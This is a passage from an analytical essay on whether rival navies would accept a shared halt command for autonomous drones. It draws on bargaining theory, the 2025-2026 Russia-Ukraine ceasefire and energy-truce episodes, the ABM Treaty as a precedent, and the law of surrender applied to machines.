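The weaker side's figure is negative whatever r is, so it always accepts a halt. The stronger side accepts only if 100r is more than 10, meaning r is above 10 percent. If r is 5 percent, the stronger side fights on, although halting would spare each side an expected loss of 5 from the disaster.

The 10 percent threshold is the stronger side's gain divided by its loss from the disaster. It would be 40 percent if the gain were 40, and 2.5 percent if the loss were 400. Two nuclear-armed navies might agree on a halt even if one were much stronger, because the stronger one would also lose a great deal in a general war. But a stronger side that expected a wider war to hurt mainly its enemy might put its own loss at only 20, and it would then accept a halt only if r exceeded 50 percent.

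### The bargain that ought to exist

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments fight when war is so costly. If both sides could foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree on something close to that result without the destruction, and both would be better off.

In the example, the weaker side could offer the stronger side something in return for halting, such as money, a withdrawal from part of the strait or a concession on fishing rights. The table shows the least the stronger side would accept and the most the weaker side would give.

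| Chance of disaster | Least the stronger side would take | Most the weaker side would give |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 2% | 8 | 12 |
| 5% | 5 | 15 |
| 10% | 0 | 20 |

Any payment between the two figures leaves both sides better off than fighting on. The figures are 200r apart, so the range of payments both sides would accept widens as the battle becomes more dangerous.

Fearon found two main reasons why rational governments might still miss such a deal. One is that each has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. In the strait, the losing navy will want to claim that the fight is about to get out of control, because a higher r makes the winner more willing to stop. The winning navy will play down the danger and hold out for more. Neither can trust the other's estimate, and they have only a few minutes to agree on terms.

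The other reason is that a government may be unable to commit to keeping the deal later, particularly if the deal would make one side stronger, as a pause in a battle easily can.

### A pause helps whoever recovers faster

The example assumes that nothing changes during the halt, but both navies would spend it reloading, repairing ships and moving reinforcements. Suppose the weaker side used the pause so well that the stronger side ended up 6 worse off than when it stopped. Halting would then be worth −6 to the stronger side, which would accept only if r exceeded 16 percent. The weaker side could promise not to use the pause this way, but it would have a strong incentive to break that promise.

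The stronger side may also recover faster, since it often has more shipyards, factories and spare crews. If the weaker side would end up 15 worse off after the pause, it accepts a halt only when r exceeds 5 percent, rather than at every value of r.

Research on ceasefires supports this worry. Warring parties sometimes stop fighting in order to rearm or tighten their hold on territory, with no intention of making peace. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* records 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts across 66 countries between 1989 and 2020, and the purpose of each. About a fifth were short humanitarian pauses, such as those to deliver relief supplies or recover the dead. But these counts don't measure how often a pause changed who won. A half-hour halt also gives a navy far less time to regroup than a ceasefire of several weeks gives a rebel army.

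A side's interest in a pause can also change for reasons unrelated to the enemy. *Muddying the Waters* (Braithwaite and Butcher, 2023) studied civil wars in African states from 1990 to 2015 and found that ceasefires failed sooner when the government's position was precarious and many different violent and nonviolent organizations were mobilizing. A government that accepts a halt while secure at home may abandon it after a month of protests.

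### Strong in one way and weak in another

So far "stronger" has meant only the side that is ahead in the current fight. Several other differences between the sides affect how they value a halt, and these don't always favor the same side.

The most obvious factor is overall strength, because a larger navy will usually expect to win and so usually have less use for a halt. But if the halt stops only autonomous weapons, each side's dependence on them also matters. A navy whose drones do most of its fighting gives up more than one that uses them mainly as scouts. A navy with many crewed ships nearby gains the most, because those ships can keep moving while the drones hold fire, as in the island landing described earlier.

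Skill in cyber and electronic attack affects both how much a navy needs a halt and how much it trusts the receivers. A navy that is good at jamming can stop some of the enemy's drones while its own keep fighting, so it has less need of a halt that would stop both fleets. It also has the best chance of finding a flaw in the enemy's halt receiver. It might therefore welcome receivers on the enemy's drones but be reluctant to install its own. The less skilled navy would have a stronger wish for reliable halts, but it would also have less trust in the receivers.

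These differences can reverse the result of the first example. Suppose A is a small country that uses drones to offset B's larger crewed forces. In an hour of fighting, A's drones do 20 units of damage to B, and A's crewed forces do 5. B's drones do 10 units of damage to A, and B's crewed forces do 15.

| | Damage A does | Damage B does | A's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Drones halt | 5 | 15 | −10 |
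| Drones and crewed forces halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a halt, the two sides are even. Halting only the drones makes A lose 10 for every hour it lasts, even though the halt stops both sides' drones equally. If a one-hour drone halt removed all risk, r, of a disaster with a loss of 100, A would accept it only if r exceeded 10 percent, while B would accept it at any r. A is the weaker country by most measures, yet it makes the same demand that the stronger side made at the start. A would not make that demand if the halt also covered crewed forces.

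B could propose the drone-only version and sincerely call it a safety measure. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments have negotiated arms control for disarmament, stability and advantage, often several at once. A would have trouble telling which of these B had in mind, and B might not have separated them itself.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* credits Thomas Schelling with the point that rivals have to weigh the benefits they would share by cooperating against the wish of each to get the best possible terms. Rivals that aren't open to a deal may never reach the technical questions about verification. For a shared halt, states would probably argue over which weapons to include before they argued over encryption.

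### Inspections that cost the weaker side more

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give another reason why rivals miss deals that would benefit both. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that it is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. Often no level of monitoring does both. They find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programs after the Gulf War, in great-power arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War superpower rivalry. Those arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

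A shared halt would be hard to verify without making the drones easier to attack. To show that every drone has a working receiver, A would have to tell B how many drones it has and where it keeps them. B could use that information to destroy them in their hangars at the start of a war. Surprise tests would create a similar risk, since every drone that turned away would reveal its presence.

Both navies would have this problem, but it would probably be worse for A, because a small force often survives by being hard to find. If inspections expose a tenth of each fleet's hiding places, B can replace what it loses, while A may lose the only weapons that offset B's army. So A may have both a greater need to know whether the other side will obey and more to lose from being inspected in return.

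### Russia and Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers a test of these arguments because both governments have repeatedly had to say whether they wanted a pause. But they were deciding whether to interrupt a war they were fighting deliberately, so Russia had stronger reasons to refuse than a navy would have in a battle that neither side had ordered.

In March 2025, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. President Vladimir Putin said he supported the idea but asked whether Ukraine would use the 30 days to mobilize soldiers and receive weapons. He also pointed out that Russian troops were advancing almost everywhere along the front. Russia agreed instead to a 30-day pause in strikes on energy infrastructure, and each side soon accused the other of breaking it. That spring Putin also declared truces of 30 hours at Easter and three days in May. This fits the simple example,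 because the side that was ahead refused a long general halt and offered pauses that were narrower or too short for the enemy to recover.

By autumn 2026, Russia was no longer clearly ahead. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, judged that Russian forces had lost the initiative across the theater, according to NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses*. According to ISW figures in Первак's *Війська РФ втрачають позиції на полі бою другий місяць поспіль*, Russia took or consolidated about 140 square kilometers in October and lost about 167. Counts for November conflict. ta3's *Moskva hlási len minimálne územné zisky* (2026) puts Russia's gains at under 20 square kilometers, while Костенко's *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (2026) reports that Ukraine retook 88 and that Russia had its fourth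 month of net losses that year.

Russia still refused to stop, claiming that Kyiv would use a pause to rearm (Massoud, 2026, *Russia rejects Ukraine war 'freeze'*). A week later the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia would not give Ukraine a respite in which to "heal its wounds" (NV, *Kremlin rejects potential ceasefires with Ukraine*). Ukraine was the side gaining ground, yet President Volodymyr Zelensky said on 10 November that the fastest way to end the war was to stop on the current front line and then negotiate (*Росія не хоче тимчасового перемир’я, бо Україна «підлікує рани»*).

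Territory taken each month is probably a poor measure of who was ahead. If it were a good one, the simple example would be wrong about both governments. Ukraine gained a net total of about 27 square kilometers in October, a tiny amount compared with the land Russia still held, so Ukraine gave up little by offering to stop. Russia may have expected to do better elsewhere. According to NV's *Kremlin rejects energy truce and 60-day election pause*, ISW thought that the Kremlin was refusing pauses in October to put as much pressure as possible on Ukraine before winter.

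Peskov's stated reason also fits the version of the example where the two sides recover at different speeds. A government that is losing ground can still refuse a halt if it thinks the enemy would use the time better. But this explanation is suspect because someone who allows for recovery, winter and political aims can explain almost any refusal afterward. Public statements by a government at war are also weak evidence of its real reasons. The safer conclusion is that whether a country is gaining or losing ground doesn't reliably predict whether it will want a halt.

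### The energy truce of October 2026

The attempts at an energy truce are a better test of halts that cover only some weapons or targets. Ukraine was hitting Russian refineries with drones, and Russia was hitting Ukrainian power plants. In September, Ravid reported in *Zelensky* (2026) that President Trump's immediate priority was to stop the Ukrainian attacks on Russian diesel, which had helped raise fuel prices in the United States and elsewhere. The drones gave Ukraine something to trade, and Zelensky said he was ready to agree.

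Russia also stood to gain from the truce. Meduza's *Kremlin calls energy truce ‘a very good idea’* (2026) quotes Peskov as saying that it would help supply Russia's own fuel market. He added that solving the world shortage would also require Ukraine to stop attacking tankers and other countries to lift their sanctions on Russian energy exports.

Trump announced an immediate energy ceasefire on 11 October, two days after a deal for Russia to supply diesel (Xinhua, *Russia says contacts continue on possible Ukraine energy truce, no progress yet*, 2026). Ukraine offered to stop hitting refineries if Russia stopped its attacks on energy sites (The Moscow Times, *Ukraine Will Stop Hitting Refineries if Russia Halts Energy Attacks, Zelensky Says*, 2026). Within a day, Ukraine said that Russia had struck a power plant and other energy sites (CBS News, *Ukraine's Zelenskyy says it's "increasingly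 evident that Russia is unwilling to accept..."*).

Ukraine paused its strikes on Russian oil refineries anyway. Zelensky said the pause lasted three days, according to Meduza's *‘We’re done’: Zelensky says Ukraine will resume strikes on Russian oil refineries* (2026). The Straits Times' *Ukraine resumes strikes on Russian refineries as Zelensky says ‘we’re done’* (2026) put it at two days and reported that Ukraine then hit an oil plant in Ryazan. Russian attacks had left 600,000 people without power. Zelensky said Ukraine would pause again only if Russia also stopped its strikes and Ukraine received more American Patriot air defenses.

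Ukraine had stopped alone, which a shared halt would prevent if both sides' weapons obeyed it. Its later terms resemble those of country A in the second example. Ukraine would stop a drone campaign that partly made up for its smaller size, but only if Russia stopped the strikes that hurt Ukraine most. It had not offered to ground all its drones. Russia's defense ministry claimed to have intercepted 604 Ukrainian drones in a single night during the pause, according to Xinhua.

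### Ways to make a halt more even

A time limit on a halt reduces what either side can gain by regrouping. *Russia Declines To Comment on Trump's Claimed Energy Ceasefire* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in October the Kremlin rejected a 60-day ceasefire for Ukrainian elections but said Putin would be willing to halt strikes for one day if Ukraine held the elections. If a drone halt were too short for anyone to reload or bring up reinforcements, the stronger side's threshold in the earlier example would fall from 16 percent back toward 10 percent. It wouldn't fall below 10 percent, because even a short halt can rescue a navy that was about to lose.

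Limiting a halt to certain places or targets can leave out whatever one side can't risk stopping. This doesn't help if one government thinks it has the advantage in what the halt still covers. Stan (2026) reported in *Kremlinul respinge armistițiul cu Ucraina cerut de Ursula von der Leyen* that on 26 November the Kremlin rejected a winter truce that would have covered only energy infrastructure and Black Sea grain exports.

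Including crewed forces would meet A's objection to a drone-only halt, but officers would have to pass the order down to their crews, making the halt as slow and uncertain as an ordinary ceasefire. A partial version seems more practical. The agreement could require every crewed warship in the strait to stay within a few kilometers of its position when the drones halt, and radar could check that it did. B's landing force would then have to stop at sea or visibly break the agreement.

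The terms of a halt needn't be identical for both sides. A War on the Rocks article questions the assumption that arms control has to preserve parity and symmetry. For example, A might exempt its coastal drones from the halt while B kept its landing ships in port, though the two governments could argue for years about whether those terms were fair.

Side payments could make up for the remaining difference. *The Causes of War*, a lecture outline, lists them and shared control as solutions for stakes that can't be divided, such as a single island. The two navies would have to agree on the payment in advance, because they couldn't negotiate during a ten-minute battle. Suppose whichever side sends the halt owes the other 12. In the first example, the weaker side would send it only if 10 + 100r exceeded 12, which means r would have to exceed 2 percent. The payment would therefore discourage it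 from sending the signal merely to escape defeat. It would also compensate the stronger side, which could have gained at most 10 by fighting.

The fee's weakness is that somebody has to set it before knowing what a battle will be about. If B thinks its landing is worth 50, it will pay 12 to stop A's drones. A fee high enough to deter B might also stop an honest navy from halting a real accident. Somebody also has to collect the money, perhaps from a deposit with an outside party, as suggested earlier.

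An outside party could also provide the compensation. Zelensky directed his request for Patriots to Washington, not Moscow. In November, according to NV, he said the United States had asked whether Ukraine would withdraw from the Donbas in exchange for NATO membership. A rich ally can make up a difference that the two enemies would never settle between themselves, but the deal then depends on the ally's continued interest.

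### Agreeing before anyone knows who will be ahead

A halt is easier to agree on before a fight, as noted earlier, and the example can be extended to show by how much. Let w be a navy's estimate of the chance that it will be the stronger side in a future battle. On average, fighting on is worth

10w − 10(1 − w) − 100r

so the navy should agree to a halt if r is greater than (2w − 1)/10. A navy that thinks it equally likely to be ahead or behind should agree at any r above zero. One that puts its chance of being ahead at 60 percent needs r to exceed 2 percent, and at 80 percent it needs r to exceed 6.

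Research on a different kind of uncertainty offers some support for this. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) describes Vaynman's argument that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control between enemies possible. Her subject is uncertainty about governments, and she doesn't claim that rivals agree more readily when they can't tell who will be stronger. But new weapons might create uncertainty about strength too. Few admirals today can be confident about how two large autonomous fleets would perform against each other.

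The two navies may be overconfident anyway. If both put their chances of being ahead at 70 percent, each will demand an r above 4 percent, although they can't both be right. Some pairs of countries are so unequal that w is close to 1 for one of them, however drone technology changes.

The uncertainty also disappears once a battle starts, so governments that rely on it would need receivers that can't be disabled before the battle is decided.

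## The ABM Treaty and accepted vulnerability to an enemy

In the 1972 ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave most of their territory undefended against each other's nuclear missiles. The treaty is probably the best-known case of two enemies deciding in advance to stay vulnerable to serious harm, so a supporter of a shared halt command could reasonably cite it. If both governments could accept that vulnerability, perhaps navy A could accept a signal that lets navy B stop navy A's drones.

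The United States and the Soviet Union promised to limit their missile defenses in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radars and interceptor missiles to destroy ballistic missiles or their warheads in flight.

### What the two countries gave up

Each country promised not to build a defense of its whole territory. It could defend two areas, each with a radius of 150 kilometers, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missile silos. Neither area could hold more than 100 interceptors. A protocol of July 1974 cut this to one area each. The United States kept the area around its missile field and the Soviet Union kept the one around Moscow, though each could switch once.

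According to the historian James Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020), a separate interim agreement left the United States with 1,056 land-based missile launchers and at least 656 on submarines. Even if a hundred Soviet interceptors had each hit a missile, about 94 percent of the American missiles would still have got through.

The two countries also gave up some faster ways to build a bigger defense. They could not develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on land vehicles, or launchers that reloaded quickly. They could build new early-warning radars only at the edges of their territory, facing outward, where the radars would be less useful for guiding interceptors over the interior.

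Each country checked on the other with its own equipment, mainly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide anything from it. This part of the treaty is most like a shared halt, because each side agreed to let enemy equipment work even though it might have been able to stop it from working well. Two navies could similarly promise not to jam the halt signal. But checking a drone's software is much harder than counting launchers and measuring radars by satellite.

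The treaty also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise suspicions, explain ambiguous activity and discuss accidental interference with monitoring. The commission could consider complaints but could not rule on them. A similar body could help two navies work out why somebody sent a halt command, or whether a late strike broke the agreement, but only after the fighting had ended.

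### Why a defense could make war more likely

The treaty's preamble justifies limiting defenses as a way to slow the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of nuclear war. Both claims may seem odd, since an interceptor can't destroy a city.

The reasoning draws heavily on *Strategy and Arms Control*, a 1961 book by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. As *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) explains, they feared a war in which both sides attacked because each thought the other was about to. They wanted arms control to reduce both the advantage of striking quickly and the penalty for responding slowly.

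Suppose two countries each have 1,000 warheads and a defense that can stop 200. In a full attack, 800 warheads get through. But if one country strikes first and destroys 80 percent of the other's warheads on the ground, the other has only 200 left to fire back, and the first country's defense can stop them all. The defense is therefore much more useful to a country that strikes first than to one that waits. Even a less effective defense can be dangerous in a crisis if each country worries that the other believes it will work this well.

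The same example explains the arms race. Suppose a country wants R warheads to reach the enemy even after a first strike. If a share s of its warheads survive the strike and the enemy can intercept I of them, the number it needs is

N = (R + I) / s

With R at 100 and s at 0.2, the country needs 500 warheads if the enemy has no defense and 1,500 if the enemy can intercept 200. Each additional warhead the enemy can intercept gives the country a reason to build five more. The enemy will then feel less safe and may build more of its own.

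### The argument from precedent

The case for treating the ABM Treaty as a precedent for a shared halt goes like this:

1. The United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left themselves open to terrible harm from each other.
2. They did so because it served both of them.
3. Rivals could therefore also accept a halt that an enemy can invoke.

Historians and strategists dispute the first two statements. The third would follow from them only if being unable to stop an enemy's missiles is similar enough to being unable to use one's own drones.

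### Whether leaders accepted being vulnerable

Well before 1972, Soviet leaders seem to have understood that their country was vulnerable. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes a 1968 Defense Ministry study that found Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. But knowing they were vulnerable did not necessarily mean agreeing to remain so, and the former officials also stressed that the United States must never feel safe enough to impose its will in Europe.

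American leaders had less choice about accepting vulnerability than the precedent suggests. President Richard Nixon wanted a missile defense, and in 1969 his defense secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites. Funding for its first phase passed the Senate that August only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie, as *The Purposes of Arms Control* recounts. Critics thought the system was expensive and technically unworkable. The United States therefore gave up a nationwide defense it might never have managed to build, whereas a navy that installs a halt receiver gives up some control over drones it already has.

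Nixon publicly argued that limiting the arms race made both countries safer. Cameron writes that Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts, but that the treaty was the best deal available while Congress opposed new weapons. According to LSE's *The Double Game*, Cameron's book on the subject finds that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson also hid their real beliefs behind strategic language.

In *The Revolution that Failed*, the political scientist Brendan Green makes a broader challenge, disputing the theory often called mutual assured destruction. It holds that once two countries have large arsenals that can survive a first strike, neither can hope to gain from a nuclear war, so competing for an advantage is pointless. Yet both superpowers kept competing after they had built such arsenals.

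Green read some 20,000 pages of archival documents, mainly to explain American decisions between 1969 and 1979. *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) describes Green's argument that the nuclear balance was delicate and that leaders knew it. A technical advance might weaken the enemy's ability to retaliate, or at least make the enemy doubt that ability. American leaders therefore used arms control to shift the arms race from numbers to technology, where they expected to do better. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made verification harder.

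The reviewers in that roundtable don't all agree. Charles Glaser thinks American forces were much less fragile than Green suggests, since an attack on either the bombers or the land-based missiles would have given the other force time to launch. But he accepts that the Soviet Union may have had reason to doubt its future ability to retaliate, partly because its submarines were easier to find than outside experts knew. Fiona Cunningham points out that the documents don't show how leaders expected a better arsenal to help them in a crisis if the Soviets could still destroy a few American cities. She also thinks China fits the older theory well, because it long kept a small arsenal meant only for retaliation.

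Even on Green's account, mutual assured destruction lasted through the Cold War. The superpowers signed a treaty that helped keep them vulnerable, but the United States, at least, never stopped looking for a way to end its own vulnerability. A navy might similarly sign a halt agreement and keep paying engineers to find ways around it.

### What each side wanted from the treaty

Even if neither country liked being vulnerable, the treaty seems to have served both, partly for reasons that had little to do with stability.

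Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, argues that the treaty held the Soviet Union to roughly the level of missile defense that Congress would pay for in the United States. American engineers could still test new systems at a range in the Pacific. Laird told senators in June 1972 that the United States would vigorously pursue an ABM technology program, partly to study defenses it might deploy if future agreements allowed them.

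The negotiations also suggest that the Pentagon wanted an advantage. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer describes how Laird and his deputy, David Packard, gave up on building a dozen sites in 1969 and began to favor strict limits on both countries. When it seemed Congress might fund more sites after all, they wanted four American sites for every Soviet one. They later proposed thousands of short-range interceptors beside American missile silos while the Soviets kept only their Moscow site. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, decided that the Soviets would accept only equality.

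The Soviet Union had its own reasons to sign. American ABM systems were its greatest concern in the talks, according to Cameron. The treaty also freed resources for a new generation of missiles with several separately aimed warheads, according to General Nikolai Detinov, a key figure in Soviet arms control cited by NIPP (2021), an American policy institute. The Nixon administration was building such missiles too, and expected to have about 3,200 of these warheads when the interim agreement expired in 1977.

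So the treaty did not stop the offensive race, despite the hope expressed in its preamble. We can't tell whether the race would have been worse without it. The formula above suggests that large defenses would have given both countries a reason to build even more warheads, but technology and domestic politics were also pushing the numbers up.

This history is mildly encouraging for a shared halt because it suggests that rivals don't need the same reasons for supporting an agreement. Maurer attributes the treaty's long life to the different time horizons of its American supporters. The treaty set immediate limits, which satisfied officials who thought defenses were inherently dangerous, and it let officials who wanted an advantage keep their research, their test site and a right to withdraw. An admiral who expected much better drones in ten years might similarly support a halt now, but would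 want to end the agreement once they arrived.

A state also has reason to be suspicious when a rival calls a proposal stabilizing. *Negotiating Primacy* argues that in the nuclear talks of the 1980s, the Reagan administration called new American weapons stabilizing and the Soviet Union's heavy land-based missiles destabilizing. By American estimates, land-based missiles carried 75 percent of Soviet strategic warheads in 1980 but only 24 percent of American ones.

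### Leaving the treaty

By the late 1990s, many of the Americans who had wanted an advantage thought missile-defense technology was ready, and they worried about small missile arsenals in countries such as North Korea. The Clinton administration tried to amend the treaty to allow more defenses, but Russia refused. President George W. Bush gave formal notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the United States left on 13 June 2002, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Maurer thinks the withdrawal was less a betrayal of the treaty than what some of its authors had always intended.

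The treaty allowed either country to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests". Such a clause is fairly safe in a ban on nationwide networks of radars and interceptors, because each side can see the other begin construction and has years to respond. A navy could disable its halt receivers overnight, so a notice period would protect its enemy only if the navy honored it.

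American policy has since moved further from accepting vulnerability. In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a defense against missile attacks of every kind, including those from countries as strong as Russia and China. The program, now called Golden Dome, is to include interceptors in space, which the ABM Treaty banned. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, described a more modest start, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due by 2028, would combine existing systems to defend against attacks by weaker states and surprise attacks on national leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would use newer technology.

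It's unclear how much of this the United States will build. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that carried out the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while Guetlein estimates his program will cost $185 billion over ten years. In November 2026, a Republican-led Senate committee sharply cut the president's $17 billion request in a draft bill (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). The White House has separately asked Congress to let it spend $5 billion more on the program under a stopgap budget, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* (2026).

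In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) calculate that a useful space-based missile defense would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, which would have to be replaced regularly as they fell out of orbit. Russia and China may be a bigger obstacle than money. Lair, Lewis and Stein think both countries could easily find ways around such a defense and would respond in destabilizing ways, much as Schelling and Halperin would have expected.

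The United States is still vulnerable to a large Russian attack, but it is no longer bound by treaty to remain so. The ABM Treaty is therefore a weaker precedent for a permanent halt command than for one that governments accept while they see no better option.

### Who stays in command of the weapons

The largest problem with the precedent is that the treaty limited defenses but left each country in full command of its own missiles. This would be a problem even if both superpowers had welcomed the treaty. Moscow could have destroyed American cities, but it could not have ordered American submarines to hold their fire. A shared halt would do nearly the opposite. B's signal would do no damage by itself, but it would stop A's drones from retaliating for damage B had already done.

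The threat of retaliation made the vulnerability that the ABM Treaty preserved tolerable. To exploit that vulnerability, a government would have had to start a nuclear war and would probably have been destroyed in it. To exploit a shared halt, B might only have to send a radio message and face some diplomatic trouble.

Schelling and Halperin test a measure by whether it raises the advantage of striking first. To apply this test to the strait, suppose each navy has 100 drones, and each drone destroys an average of 0.4 enemy drones when it fires. If B fires first, it destroys 40 of A's drones. The 60 survivors fire back and destroy 24 of B's, so B comes out 16 ahead in the first exchange. If B can halt A's drones immediately after firing, the survivors never fire back and B comes out 40 ahead. Such a halt would make a surprise attack more tempting, which is what Schelling and Halperin wanted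 arms control to prevent.

The navies could delay every halt long enough for one reply, which would bring B's advantage back down to 16. But the delay would be a problem in a real accident, because a runaway fight grows with every round.

Exempting coastal defenses from the halt, as suggested earlier, would protect A better, because A could still retaliate with them. The argument for accepting vulnerability while keeping the power to retaliate can then support a halt that stops some weapons from retaliating, as long as other weapons can still be used to punish misuse. If a country relies on its drones to offset a stronger enemy, the logic of the ABM Treaty counts against a halt, because that logic favors protecting whatever the country would retaliate with.

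*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, draws on the same Cold War precedent to describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state that tries to dominate others through advanced AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This could range from cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. In one respect, such sabotage is closer to a shared halt than the ABM Treaty is, because the rival disables a machine instead of threatening to punish its owner. But the rival acts against the owner's wishes, as with jamming or hacking, whereas a shared halt requires a government to build the enemy's access into its own weapons.

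## Surrender and protective signals that machines can recognize

Soldiers have to stop attacking an enemy who surrenders, even in the middle of an assault they are winning. This rule is the strongest precedent for a shared halt and, unlike the ABM Treaty, lets people on the losing side stop attacks on themselves during the battle.

### What the law requires

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions:

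- Article 40 forbids a force to order that there shall be no survivors, to threaten this, or to fight on that basis.
- Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, including anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". The protection lasts only while the person commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape.
- Article 37 forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing enemies by inviting them to trust in a legal protection and then betraying that trust. Pretending to surrender is a standard example. Camouflage, decoys and false information are lawful tricks because they don't exploit any such protection.

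Article 41 also covers people whom an attacker should recognize as hors de combat, so an attacker can't avoid the duty by failing to look.

The treaties don't spell out what makes a surrender valid. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, set out three conditions:

1. The person does something that clearly shows they no longer intend to fight.
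2. In the circumstances, the enemy can reasonably notice the offer and respond to it.
3. The person submits unconditionally to the captor's authority.

Laying down weapons and raising both hands meets the first condition almost everywhere. A white flag may not, because it traditionally means a wish to negotiate. At Goose Green, in the Falklands War of 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag. A British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept a surrender and were shot dead, apparently because another group of Argentines was still fighting. The second condition excludes, for example, an antiaircraft crew who fire at one plane and raise their hands seconds before the next one attacks.

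Lawyers disagree about whether protection also depends on the enemy being able to take the person prisoner. The US military's manual protects a surrendering soldier only if accepting the surrender is feasible. Jasutis and colleagues reply that Article 41 contains no such condition. Captors who can't guard or escort their prisoners have to release them unharmed.

This matters for drones, which can't physically detain anyone. Military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010 describe two Iraqi insurgents who got out of a truck and tried to surrender to an American Apache helicopter. A military lawyer advised the crew that nobody can surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed both men. Jasutis and colleagues agree with another scholar that this advice was "dogmatic and wrong". If people can surrender to a helicopter, they can presumably surrender to a drone.

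### Whether a machine can tell

The philosopher Robert Sparrow doubted that drones would be able to notice a surrender. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), he saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't recognize one, but expected the task to stay difficult for perhaps several decades.

Part of the difficulty was perception, because software could pick out a tank far more easily than it could tell whether a soldier in smoke had dropped his rifle and left cover. Computer vision has improved enormously since 2015, so this part of the argument has weakened more than the rest. The signs of surrender also vary between countries and types of unit. A tank crew turns the turret backward, opens the hatches and climbs out, while a submarine surfaces and flies a white flag. Sparrow therefore thinks that recognizing surrender means recognizing intentions. The soldier intends to stop fighting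 and submit, intends the enemy to see this, and intends the sign to be so plain that an enemy who missed it would be negligent. A machine would also have to distinguish a real surrender from a pretense.

The machine could be required to perform as well as soldiers actually do in battle, as well as they would if they made every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. Sparrow doesn't choose among these standards, but notes that the lowest suits people who mainly want fewer deaths, and the higher ones suit people who think each surrendered soldier has a right to safety.

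A weapon that can't recognize surrender may still be acceptable on what Sparrow calls a "tight leash". A heavy torpedo can run for up to 40 minutes, and its target might surrender in that time. Sinking the ship would be a tragedy but not a war crime, because somebody had checked the target before firing. On a "long leash", an underwater drone might hunt every warship in a wide area for months, and nobody would have checked the particular ship it sank.

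Sparrow objects to the long leash because the user may not have taken reasonable precautions for the people on that ship, and because the practice comes close to giving no quarter, which Article 40 forbids. If launching such a weapon counts as attacking everything it might strike, the chance of attacking somebody who has surrendered also grows with the number of possible targets. But Sparrow remains undecided, because the launch might be acceptable if the chance of hitting a surrendered ship is low enough.

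Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, defends autonomous weapons against this kind of criticism by arguing that the law regulates attacks, not weapons. A bomb can't recognize surrender either, and the commander is responsible for choosing a weapon that suits the situation. A machine also doesn't need to infer a person's intent to surrender, because Article 41 requires the person to express it clearly. Software can learn to detect raised hands and dropped rifles, and by some accounts South Korean sentry guns have long had this ability.

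Wood seems right about honest surrenders, but his argument is weaker on false ones, because software that spares everyone who raises their hands would comply with Article 41 and still be easy to fool. Sparrow expects that troops would signal surrender whenever such a weapon caught them in the open and resume fighting once it had moved on.

Wood and Sparrow disagree less about which uses are acceptable than their conclusions suggest. In a footnote, Wood accepts that a weapon sure to kill every enemy fighter would violate Article 40. Autonomous weapons therefore arguably need at least some way to recognize people who are out of the fight, or a use that avoids the problem, such as a single strike with no second attack on the wounded. That exception is much like Sparrow's tight leash. So even Wood, who defends autonomous weapons, thinks many of them should be able to stop in response to something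 the enemy does. The idea behind a shared halt is less foreign to military law than the backdoor objection implies.

### Surrenders to drones in Ukraine

In 1991, long before autonomous weapons became a widespread concern, Iraqi soldiers on an island near Kuwait City signaled to a low-flying, remotely controlled American drone that they wanted to surrender. Coalition troops then landed and captured them.

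Ukraine created a procedure for surrendering to drones. Jasutis and colleagues describe how it worked in late 2022. A Russian soldier called the "I Want to Live" hotline, received coordinates, waited there for a drone and raised his hands when he saw it. The operator moved the drone up and down to show that he had understood, and the soldier followed it to Ukrainian troops. If the soldier lost the drone, he waited for another. The project's spokesman said in January 2023 that the hotline had been getting 200 to 300 calls a day since September, but that figure does not show how many callers surrendered.

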